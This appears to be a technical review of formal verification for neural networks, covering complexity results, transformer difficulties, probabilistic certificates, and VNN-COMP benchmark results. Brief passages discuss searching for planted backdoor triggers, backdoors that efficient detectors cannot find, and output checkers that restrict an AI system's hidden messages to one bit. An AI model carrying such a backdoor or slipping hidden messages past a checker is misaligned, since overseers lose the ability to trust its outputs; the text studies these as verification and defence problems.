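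A patch of nine pixels with 256 levels each has 2^72 possible versions, or about 5 × 10^21. If an exact verifier checked one per millisecond, checking them all would take about 150 billion years. A better search might need far fewer checks, but Wurm shows that no method can always succeed with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes that allow more and more alternations between "there is" and "for every", and researchers generally believe its levels are all different.

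Low node counts on ordinary queries therefore show only that checking a single trigger may take little computation. The competition has not measured the whole search, because each query tests only whether a counterexample exists. Wurm's theorem covers the worst case and does not settle whether trigger searches are easy on typical networks. For networks from an untrusted source, he cites Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find.

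The proof depends on the finite alphabet. Suppose the only clause is "u or not u", which is always true. For u = 0 and u = 1, M is 1 and there is no trigger. But in Wurm's network both "u" and "not u" count as 0 when u is 1/2, so M is 0 and the network chooses the target class. A search over real-valued patches would therefore report a trigger even though no allowed patch is one. Wurm suggests that this may be why some detectors reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It is an open question whether the real-valued version is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

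A negative answer to the trigger question would also not rule out every dangerous patch. A planted patch that works on 99% of inputs is dangerous, but it is not a trigger in the exact sense, which requires it to work on every input. Wurm cites a procedure by Pham and Sun that addresses this by certifying that no patch of a given shape reaches a given success rate.

### Softmax, normalisation and smooth activations

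Most current language models are transformers, which, unlike ReLU networks, contain parts that no case split makes linear. One of these is attention, which gives each position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions. The model computes a score s_i for each position and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

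If two positions have scores s and 0, the first position's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), an S-shaped curve with no straight section. Each score is a sum of products of input-dependent quantities, and the model multiplies the resulting weight by another such quantity. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, which also depends on the input. Many models also replace max(0, z) with a smooth function such as z/(1 + e^(−z)).

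A verifier can still enclose these curves between straight lines and split the input set into smaller pieces. The line joining two points on the curve y = x² lies above the curve by up to w²/4, where w is the horizontal distance between the points. Halving the interval quarters this gap, but no finite number of cuts removes it. The pieces must be narrower than 0.2 for a gap of less than 0.01, and narrower than 0.002 for a gap of less than 0.000001. For such a network, a verifier can at best guarantee to finish when the margin is not zero. If the margin is exactly zero, it may keep splitting forever, whereas a ReLU network has a finite number of on/off cases.

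The worst-case classification also changes with the usual S-shaped activations. Wurm reports that checking monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is then ∀ℝ-hard. The corresponding class for "there is" questions, ∃ℝ, contains every problem that reduces to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ includes all of NP and possibly harder problems.

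Multiplying unknown quantities can by itself make verification ∃ℝ-complete. Wurm considers an auditor who asks whether small faults in the stored weights could push the output into an unsafe range. Because the weights may be faulty, they are unknown, and they multiply other unknown values. Answering the auditor's question is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without activation functions, for which ordinary verification takes only polynomial time. Wurm's theorem does not cover attention, although attention also multiplies unknown quantities.

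Exactness could instead refer to the computer's own arithmetic, where every number has a fixed number of bits and the set of possible inputs is finite. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in this sense is PSPACE-complete when the conditions are also stated in terms of bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. A language model's input is also finite, since it is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

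### A small vision transformer and a sentence classifier

The 2025 competition included transformers, but very small ones. Kaulen and colleagues describe its ViT benchmark, which uses two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters to classify CIFAR-10 images. A language model with a billion parameters is about 13,000 times as large. One vision transformer has two layers and cuts each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads and classify about 60% of images correctly.

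The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept softmax but replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses stored averages instead of computing new ones for each input, so it is an affine function that a verifier doesn't need to relax. This makes the networks easier to verify than ordinary transformers of the same size.

The queries are local and allow each pixel to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The team removed images for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple bound gave a proof, then kept 100 random images per network, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. This filtering removed the easiest proofs and most of the false properties, so a tool's success rate on this benchmark does not measure its success rate on ordinary images. Of the seven ranked tools, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT took part in the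 benchmark, according to the tool teams' own descriptions.

All seven tools took part in safeNLP, the benchmark closest to language. Its network is a sentence classifier with 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. The inputs are an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. The tools verify only the classifier and treat the embedding as given.

A proof for a box of embeddings therefore establishes little about the language model. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and the embedding of a harmless rewording may lie outside the box. To guarantee the same label for every rewording, someone would have to define which sentences count as rewordings and bound the language model's output on all of them. Bounding the output requires analysing the full transformer, including its softmax and normalisation.

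### Properties without a formula

A verifier can check whether the correct label has the highest score, but it cannot determine from the outputs whether an answer is honest. Whether "the bridge is open" is true depends on the bridge, so the query would need a model of the relevant part of the world. Even truth would not be enough to establish honesty, because, as Dickson points out, true statements and genuine photographs can mislead people when presented out of context.

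Honesty also depends on how an answer relates to the information inside the model. Two models that compute the same function meet the same conditions on inputs and outputs, but one might represent the correct answer internally and output a different one, while the other does not represent the correct answer at all. A formula for honesty would therefore have to refer to internal states, and researchers would first have to agree on which states count as the model's information about a question.

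One way round this is to learn the specification from human judgements, but Dalrymple and colleagues list several problems. Even unlimited data often fail to determine people's preferences uniquely, and the learned specification is usually itself a network that people cannot interpret. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may also stop doing so once a system optimises for it. A proof against such a learned specification would show only that one network's outputs satisfy another network.

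Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than that of a component. For example, engineers can define safe driving without formally defining a correctly recognised object. This works for a car because the harm is a physical event, whereas a chatbot's harm often depends on what a reader comes to believe.

### What weaker guarantees give up

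If an exact answer is infeasible, an auditor can use bounds that are sound but incomplete. The verifier stops after the relaxation and answers either "proved" or "unknown". This works for softmax and other smooth functions because each needs only valid upper and lower bounds. But over-estimates in early layers carry over into later ones, so "unknown" becomes more likely in deeper networks. The ViT benchmark consists of images for which a simple bound gave "unknown". α,β-CROWN now also applies branch and bound to smooth functions to tighten such bounds. PyRAT's team claims completeness only for ReLU networks.

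Probabilistic certificates scale better because they rely on running the network. NNV, another entrant in 2025, offers one based on conformal prediction. The simplest version of this method runs the network on a random sample of inputs and records an error score for each. If the sample has 999 inputs, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of scoring no higher than the worst of them. The network's size affects only the time each run takes. The guarantee does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, and random sampling is unlikely to find a particular nine-pixel trigger, since a random patch has only a 1 in 2^72 chance of matching it.

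Even without an attacker, sampling gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take about three million miles without a failure. They also warn that the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

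The competition accepts a tool's claim that a property holds without checking the evidence behind it. SobolBox, which came last of the seven, samples the inputs and refines the extreme outputs. It can report a property as proved with high confidence but without a sound proof. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10.

A third option is to understand the mechanism inside a network and use it in a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that networks learn, to turn a network into code that people can verify. A proof about the code would apply to the original network only if someone also showed that both compute the same function. Wurm notes that checking whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is itself coNP-complete.

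Running the code in place of the network avoids this problem, but the code must then perform as well as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are better at learning algorithms than at executing them. As a modest first test, they propose training a network to sort lists and recovering the sorting algorithm from its weights. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning on the tasks that suit machine learning best. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a good strategy can be much more complicated than the world in which it operates. For example, a program that plays chess well is longer than the rules of chess.

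The remaining option is to leave the model unverified and check each output. The reply to the critics describes a design in which an advanced AI system controls a machine while a checker looks a couple of steps ahead. A simpler backup controller takes over if the machine is about to enter a state from which the backup could not bring it back to safety. For problems with a single correct answer, the checker could also require a proof that the answer is unique. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which limits any hidden message to one bit.

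Output checking approves one action at a time, so it supports no general claim about the model. It also depends on the world model, and Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. The reply's co-author proposes monitoring the running system and switching to a more cautious policy when observations depart from the world model's predictions.

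## What makes one query cost more than another

Anyone planning an audit would want to estimate how much computation it will take before starting the verifier. The number of linear regions in the input set determines this for verifiers that enumerate regions, but not for branch and bound. In the unit-square example, branch and bound needed either one node or five for the same four regions, depending on the threshold. That network had only three neurons, but researchers have since run a similar test on networks of practical size by changing how a network computes a function without changing the function itself.

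### The same function with more unstable neurons

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, present a tool called ReluSplitter. By default it looks for neurons that are always on over the query's input set and replaces each of them with three. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation and τ a number strictly between its lower and upper bounds. In the simplest version, the new neurons compute

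a = max(0, z − τ)
b = max(0, τ − z)
m = max(0, a − b + τ)

For every input, a − b equals z − τ, so m equals max(0, z), as before. But a and b both switch at z = τ, which lies between the bounds, so the verifier now has two unstable neurons instead of none.

In the paper's example, the pre-activation is z = x1 + x2 + 1, with x1 between 1 and 4 and x2 between 1 and 2, so z ranges from 3 to 7. The value of τ is 4.5. The network already has two other unstable neurons. The number of unstable neurons, U, rises from 2 to 4, which raises 2^U from 4 to 16.

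The relaxation also gets looser. When z is 4.5, a and b are really both 0, but the triangle relaxation lets each go up to 2.5 × 1.5/4, or about 0.94. The verifier must then allow for any value of m between about 3.56 and 5.44, whereas before the only possible value was 4.5.

Li and Nguyen started from queries that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. The altered networks are larger, which could by itself slow a verifier down, so they also built a control copy of each network with the same number of extra neurons, but with those neurons always on. They tripled the time limit for both versions and took the median of five runs. The table gives each running time as a multiple of the original network's.

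| Queries | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| | Marabou | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 57 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| | nnenum | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 150 |
| | Marabou | 0.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 20 |
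| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 66 |
| | nnenum | 1.6 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (86) | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 26 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10, residual (67) | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 186 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 79 |

The median slowdowns are much lower than the means because many of the original queries were trivial, and fixed overhead such as loading the network took up most of their running time. Harder queries tended to slow down more. Some slowdowns are underestimates because the time limit cut those runs short. Li and Nguyen reran 55 of the timed-out CIFAR-10 queries with a 20-minute limit, and the verifiers solved only seven.

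The original and altered networks compute the same function, so neither the function's linear regions nor the margin can explain the extra time. Each replacement adds a switching plane, which raises the number of activation regions. But a and b are never on together, so one replacement can at most double that number (ignoring the plane itself), while it multiplies 2^U by four.

A network with few linear regions can therefore still be slow to verify. Each replacement both adds neurons to split and loosens the relaxation, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the slowdown. Training is also unlikely to produce such matched pairs of neurons, and a verifier that detected them could merge them again.

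### What an unstable neuron can cost

The number of unstable neurons, U, bounds the worst-case size of the search tree. Once the verifier has fixed all U neurons on or off, the network is affine on the remaining inputs, and one linear program settles that case. The verifier never needs to split the same neuron twice on one path, so each path contains at most U splits, and the tree has at most 2^U leaves and 2^(U+1) − 1 nodes.

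If tighter bounds or different training make ΔU of these neurons stable, the limit on the number of leaves drops to 2^(U−ΔU). Stabilizing ten neurons divides the limit by 1,024, and stabilizing twenty divides it by about a million. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) treats the number of ReLUs that need branching as the main obstacle to fast verification. By its reasoning, a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

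The number of unstable neurons depends heavily on the input set. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which covers queries comparing several runs of a network, reports averages of 17, 36, 83 and 406 unstable ReLUs out of 2,068 in four settings with increasingly wide input sets. The limit 2^U therefore rises from about 10^5 to about 10^122, although the network's weights stay the same.

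Li and colleagues report that the running time of mixed-integer solvers in their tests grew exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables, and a solver needs one such variable per unstable neuron. But growth can be far slower than the worst-case limit. Two of the MNIST classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues tested have the same architecture and averaged 121 and 546 unstable neurons. The extra 425 multiply the limit by about 10^128, but the mean number of search nodes rose by a factor of only about 400.

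Better verifiers also reduce the work by a smaller factor than the formula gives for removing just a few unstable neurons. With clipping, Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of subproblems by at most 96%, a factor of 25, while removing five unstable neurons would lower the worst-case limit by a factor of 32. The α,β-CROWN team told Kaulen and colleagues that clipping reduced the running time by over 50% on queries about the stability of neural controllers, equivalent to removing slightly more than one unstable neuron.

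### How the number of inputs matters

A verifier can split the input set instead of splitting neurons, but this works well only when there are few inputs. Halving every side of a d-dimensional box produces 2^d smaller boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 2^784 for an MNIST image. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT can split inputs on small problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) also describes neuron splitting as the method that scales to high-dimensional inputs.

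The number of inputs also affects how many neurons are unstable. If each input can move by ε in either direction, a first-layer pre-activation with weights w1, …, wd can move by up to

ε(|w1| + … + |wd|).

Designers usually scale a neuron's initial weights roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so the sum of their absolute values grows roughly like √d. For the same ε, a neuron's range would be about 12 times as wide with 784 inputs as with five, and a wider range is more likely to include zero.

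Input splitting probably explains the first row of the ReluSplitter table, where α,β-CROWN took no longer on the altered ACAS Xu networks than on the originals. Splitting the input box into smaller boxes narrows the range of z in each one. The narrower range often excludes τ, which makes both added neurons stable without splitting them.

Few inputs do not guarantee a low cost, however, as the long stability proof for the quadrotor controller shows.

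### Relaxation error and margin

At each node, the relaxation gives a bound that lies some distance beyond the true worst output, called the relaxation error. If the property holds, the verifier can close the node exactly when this error is no larger than the margin at that node, so a wider margin allows a looser relaxation.

For a single neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation's error is largest at z = 0, where it equals u·|l|/(u + |l|). Bounds of −1 and 1 give an error of 0.5, and halving both bounds halves the error. Later layers multiply these errors by their weights and add them up.

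The margin can strongly affect how much computation a query takes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 40 unstable neurons each contribute 0.05 to the error at the root, for a total of 2, and fixing a neuron removes only its own contribution.

| Margin | Neurons to fix in each branch | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 0.5 | 30 | about 1 billion |

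In a real search, fixing one neuron usually tightens the bounds on others, and some branches have a much wider margin than the query as a whole. Growth is therefore normally slower than in the table.

The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how often a verifier can do without a search. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample with an attack and then tries two relaxations, but it never branches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN, a more complex verifier, proved 1,982. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, so most of α,β-CROWN's advantage was in proofs. These totals exaggerate the value of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and participated in 17 benchmarks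 rather than 24.

Tightening the bounds on hidden neurons during the search can reduce the error. Clipping does this, whereas verifiers often keep the initial bounds throughout.

For example, let x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and suppose an earlier split requires x1 + 2x2 ≥ 1. Another neuron has the pre-activation z = x1 + x2 + 0.5, whose lower bound over the original box is −1.5. The version of clipping that needs less computation shrinks the box. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be at least 0, which raises the lower bound to −0.5 but leaves the neuron unstable.

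Complete clipping minimises z under the constraint itself. It does so by choosing a penalty β ≥ 0 for violating the constraint and maximising

0.5 + β − |1 − β| − |1 − 2β|.

This function consists of straight pieces that meet at β = 1/2 and β = 1, so it is enough to check these points and β = 0. The maximum is 0.5, so z is always positive in this branch and the neuron needs no split. More inputs add more such points, but the search still has only one variable per constraint. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for their method on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a general linear-programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations.

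### The limit for relaxations of single neurons

Even with the best l and u, some error remains if the verifier relaxes each neuron separately. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of max(0, z) between l and u, so no convex relaxation of one neuron at a time can be tighter, however much computation the verifier uses to optimise it.

Considering several neurons together can remove this error. In the unit-square example, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) and f = h1 + h2 − (x1 + 1)/2. Adding up the separate triangles gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1/2, which leads to the root bound of 0.5. But on the square, the stronger inequality

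h1 + h2 ≤ x1

also holds. The difference h1 + h2 − x1 is a convex function, so its maximum on the square is at a corner, and it is zero at all four corners. With this inequality, f is at most (x1 − 1)/2, and therefore at most 0, which is the true maximum. The verifier can now prove "f ≤ 0.3" with one node instead of five.

An inequality of this kind is called a cutting plane. It holds for everything the network can compute but excludes some points that the relaxation allowed. Useful cutting planes are hard to find, because with 121 unstable neurons there are 7,260 pairs to consider and far more groups of three or four. If a verifier could always find enough cutting planes in polynomial time to make the relaxation exact, it could answer every query in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

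*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) obtains cutting planes from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has closed the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. If a_i is 1 when neuron i is on and 0 when it is off, any remaining counterexample must satisfy

a1 + a2 + (1 − a3) ≤ 2.

If neuron 3 made no difference to the proof, the stronger inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 1 is also valid and excludes twice as many patterns. The method finds such improvements by scoring each neuron's influence. It produced hundreds of useful cutting planes during a search and verified more queries on a wide range of benchmarks.

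A verifier can also encode only some of the unstable neurons exactly and relax the others. *Solution-Aware Vs Global ReLU Selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a short initial run of α,β-CROWN. On convolutional networks with up to 2 million parameters, the combination reduced undecided queries by up to 40%, leaving 8–15% undecided. The average time per query ranged from 46 to 417 seconds.

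### The order of the splits

Two verifiers with the same relaxation may need very different numbers of nodes because they split the neurons in a different order. A split is most useful when it also fixes other neurons, and preferably in both branches. In Marabou, Davis and colleagues score a split that fixes p further neurons in one branch and q in the other by

pq/(p + q + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3.

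When two splits fix the same total number of neurons, the more balanced one gives a lower 2^U limit on the number of leaves. With 20 unstable neurons, both splits here fix ten further neurons in total. The unbalanced split leaves 10 unstable neurons in one branch and 18 in the other, so the search may still need 2^10 + 2^18, or about 263,000, leaves. The balanced split leaves 14 in each branch, so the maximum is 2 × 2^14, or about 33,000, which is about an eighth as many.

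Davis and colleagues report that lookahead solved up to 57% more queries, but this figure comes from a single combination of verifier, splitting rule and benchmark. On 235 queries whose input sets depend on activation patterns, Marabou solved 47 with lookahead and 30 without. When they changed the depth setting from five to four or six, it solved 36, which is 20% more than without lookahead. With the same splitting rule on the other benchmarks, Marabou solved between one query fewer and nine more with lookahead. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead added at most one solved query per benchmark.

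These gains are over rules that are already good, so they do not show how much extra computation a poor order would require. The best order also varies from query to query, so *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice, based on information the verifier has gathered about the current case.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* describes a case that limits how much the order of splits can help. Its CIFAR model had many more unstable neurons than its MNIST and traffic-sign models, despite a similar layer structure. With so many unstable neurons, each split improved the bound only slightly, so no split was especially worth choosing first.

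### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network so that it takes less computation to verify. The 2018 work on ReLU stability did this by training networks so that fewer ReLUs switch within the input sets to be verified. Interval-bound training passes a whole box of inputs through the network with interval arithmetic and penalises the worst output that the resulting bounds allow, which favours weights that keep the bounds tight. Set-based training, developed by the team that built the verifier CORA, uses zonotopes instead of boxes. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map, and it can record that two neurons rise and fall together, which separate intervals cannot.

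Tjeng and colleagues ran verification queries on two MNIST classifiers with the same architecture but different training. On average, a query took almost 40 times as long on the classifier trained with adversarial examples as on the one trained to keep a worst-case bound low.

The CORA benchmark extends this comparison to three training methods: standard, interval-bound and set-based. Ladner and colleagues describe a network with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, which the CORA team trained with each method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images. The resulting nine networks come with 180 queries and an average time limit of 30 seconds. They share the same architecture, so differences between networks trained on the same dataset must come from the weights and the queries. But the competition ranks verifiers, so its overall scores do not measure how much each training method helped.

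Another benchmark from 2026 shows that networks trained for certification can still be slow to verify. Its six convolutional networks were trained with a method that combines interval bounds with adversarial examples. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change to the image alters the label.

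| Dataset and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
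| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training for the larger change of 8/255 gave CIFAR-10 networks that rarely timed out but lost over 26 percentage points of accuracy. Part of this loss comes from the harder robustness requirement rather than from making verification easier. All six networks had certified training, so the table doesn't show how much time this training saved.

The wide CIFAR-10 network in the second row is the most accurate of the six, but its certified accuracy is nearly six points lower than that of the narrower one. The timeouts make it impossible to tell which of the two is more robust, because if every timed-out property were true, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. Over all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, and these would take about 35 days to run one after another.

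### Estimating the cost in advance

No single factor on this list predicts the running time well. For example, the averages that Tjeng and colleagues measured show that the number of unstable neurons is a poor predictor.

| Classifier | Unstable neurons | Share of all ReLUs | Mean nodes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 1,906 | 1.8% | 41 | 15 s |
| MNIST, trained with a bound | 121 | 2.5% | 1.9 | 3.5 s |
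| MNIST, trained on adversarial examples | 546 | 11% | 750 | 136 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 298 | 60% | 4,641 | 312 s |

The network with by far the most unstable neurons was the second fastest to verify. Ranking the four networks by their share of unstable neurons gives almost the same order as ranking them by speed, but four networks are too few to establish a rule. Difficulty also varied between queries on the same network. On the classifier trained on adversarial examples, at least half of the queries needed no nodes but the mean was 750, even though the allowed change per pixel was the same for every image.

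Much of this variation probably comes from the margin, but knowing the exact margin would already answer the query, so a predictor has to rely on estimates. The worst output found by an attack gives an upper bound on the margin of a true property. E-Globe, the verifier by Li and colleagues, bounds the worst output from both sides as it searches, which narrows the possible range of the margin but requires some of the computation that the estimate was meant to avoid.

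The causes of a timeout are harder to study when the query's correct answer is unknown. If no verifier finishes a query, researchers do not know whether there was a proof or a counterexample to find. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs queries whose properties are guaranteed to hold, so researchers can examine verifiers' failures to prove them.

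Researchers often find out how hard a query is by running a verifier on it. Liao and colleagues use a short run of α,β-CROWN to separate easy queries from those that need more computation. For the benchmark of certified networks, the designer sorted the 60,000 runs by measured time into four groups (up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timeouts) and drew two or three queries per network from each group.

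## Which networks and queries the measurements come from

The benchmark of certified networks draws a few queries from each time group, so hard queries make up a much larger share of it than of the 60,000 test-image queries it came from. α,β-CROWN left 5% of those original queries undecided with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that it left 22 of the 60 selected queries (37%) undecided in the 2026 competition. The competition's limit was shorter, about 360 seconds per query, but 18 of the 60 queries had been selected because they had already timed out.

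Both percentages are correct, but they describe different populations. Every median or average cost in the literature also depends on who chose the networks and queries, and how. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition is the best place to study this, because its organisers publish the rules and the benchmark proposers explain most of their choices.

### Who proposes and who votes

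Anyone who proposes a VNN-COMP benchmark supplies the networks, the properties and a way to generate the queries from a random seed, and sets a time limit for each query. The limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows six queries of an hour each or 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each.

The teams that enter verifiers then vote on the proposals. In 2025, a benchmark joined the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and the extended track if it received at least one vote. Every proposal qualified, 16 for the regular track and 9 for the extended track.

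Many of the people who propose benchmarks also enter a verifier in the competition. Judging by the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected, members of competing teams proposed at least 12 of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of these. Such teams know which queries are hard for current methods, but they also have a reason to propose networks that their own tools can load.

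Participants have time to prepare for the benchmarks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for the tools' final scripts, with the vote on 29 May. In 2025, teams had to fix their settings before they saw the final queries, but they could tune a tool for each benchmark. An auditor with an unfamiliar network would have to do this tuning first or accept longer running times.

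The mix of benchmarks also affects the totals. In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 queries (95%), including all 1,080 from safeNLP, the benchmark of small sentence classifiers. Without safeNLP, its share falls to 92%. Of the 124 queries it did not solve, 71 come from CIFAR-100, 27 from CORA and 25 from TinyImageNet.

### Filters that remove easy queries

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team picked test images at random, then dropped every query that CROWN, a basic bound propagation method with no search, could prove. The team kept queries with known counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to detect wrong proofs. The ViT benchmark was filtered in a similar way but left those queries out.

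The ml4acopf benchmark consists of networks that predict settings for a power grid. To avoid easy queries, its proposers instead adjusted the size of the input set and the threshold until a simple attack no longer found a counterexample.

The 2026 results for SuperSimple, the verifier that never branches, show how much these filters matter:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by SuperSimple | Refuted by α,β-CROWN |
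|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Certified networks | 60 | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved nothing. The filter had already removed the queries that a basic bound could prove, and SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor, may also have run out of time on some of the others. Because of the filter, queries in this benchmark take more computation than queries about random test images on the same network. On the CORA benchmark, which has no such filter, branching solved only a handful more queries.

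### Training, simplification and time limits

Other choices make the queries easier. The α,β-CROWN team trained its CIFAR-100 networks with the same CROWN bounds that it later used as a filter. The safeNLP classifiers were trained against attacks that searched the same kind of boxes that the queries cover. The controllers in lsnc come from a training method that itself uses branch and bound.

Proposers also simplify networks so that verifiers can handle them. The Yolo benchmark replaces most of an object detector with a much smaller network. In lsnc, a small ReLU network replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion so that the verifier doesn't have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof then applies to the approximate quadrotor, and relying on it for a real one would first require a bound on the approximation error.

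Benchmark designers also choose how large an input set each query covers. MetaRoom tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when a robot's camera moves. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. In 2025, PyRAT solved all 100 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 99. Most other benchmarks also use small boxes around data points, but cersyve checks whether a safety condition holds in every state of a control system. It has only 12 queries, and its systems have two to six state variables.

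Time limits exclude the slowest queries. The 186 ACAS Xu queries share a six-hour cap, so each gets 116 seconds, although Reluplex originally needed 50 hours for one of them. Several tools now solve every ACAS Xu query within the limit. But if a new network took a day per query, its queries would only be recorded as timeouts. The organisers are somewhat flexible about the cap. In 2026, the limits totalled 11.5 hours for ml4acopf and 15 hours for LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing controller.

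The vote probably favours networks that many tools support, because a team earns no points on a benchmark its tool cannot load. It does not necessarily favour easy queries. In 2025, lsnc was in the extended track, even though α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of its queries. No other tool solved any of them.

The filters raise the measured amount of computation and the other choices mostly lower it, so no single correction would turn competition results into figures for networks in general use.

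### Random formulas turned into networks

The competition also includes networks that nobody trained. SAT ReLU turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks, using a construction similar to the one in the hardness proof of Katz and colleagues. Edoardo Manino created it to test verifiers for bugs, which requires queries with known answers.

The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs are all 0 or 1 and make every clause true. The second is positive if any input is a fraction. A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, so the property is false exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

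The results for 2025 were:

| Verifier | Proved (of 50 true properties) | Refuted (of 50 false properties) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 10 |

SobolBox also gave 33 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

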